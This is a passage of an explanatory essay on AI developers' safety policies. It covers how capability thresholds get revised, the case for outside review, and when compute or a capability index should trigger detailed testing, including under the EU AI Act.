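Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. The July version clarifies that AI could do a great deal of the research without crossing the threshold, provided that overall progress did not speed up. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and steady progress would show that none was happening. But a company that gains from continuing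 to develop its models should not be the only judge of such changes.

Publishing each change, as Anthropic does, makes it easier for outsiders to object. Anthropic also recommends that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Its own policy requires outside review in two cases: when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. Kaplan's proposal to have independent evaluators work inside the companies would give outsiders an earlier say.

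### What a single number is still good for

Running every detailed test on every version of every model would be impractical, so developers need a simple rule for when to test. A single number works much better for this than for deciding what a model may do, because an error usually does less harm. If the number is too cautious, the developer runs some unnecessary tests.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of other improvements. A rule based on compute adjusts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold. If it grows 81-fold a year, the next assessment is due in less than four months. At that faster pace, a fixed six-month schedule would allow effective compute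 to grow ninefold between assessments.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses compute to decide which models need closer attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but can still sell the model. The developer can also contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

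A general capability index could serve the same purpose while also reflecting gains from reinforcement learning. If an index predicts the arrival of a dangerous ability to within ten months, a developer could start detailed tests ten months before the expected date. Acting that early would be much less of a burden under a rule that only required more testing than under one that stopped development. OpenAI already reports a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index alongside its assessments of biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

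An index would still miss a specialised model with a low general score. Developers could cover that case by also testing after any training aimed at a dangerous field and after adding major new tools. GPT‑6 Cyber would then need new cybersecurity tests even if its general score were no higher than Astra's.
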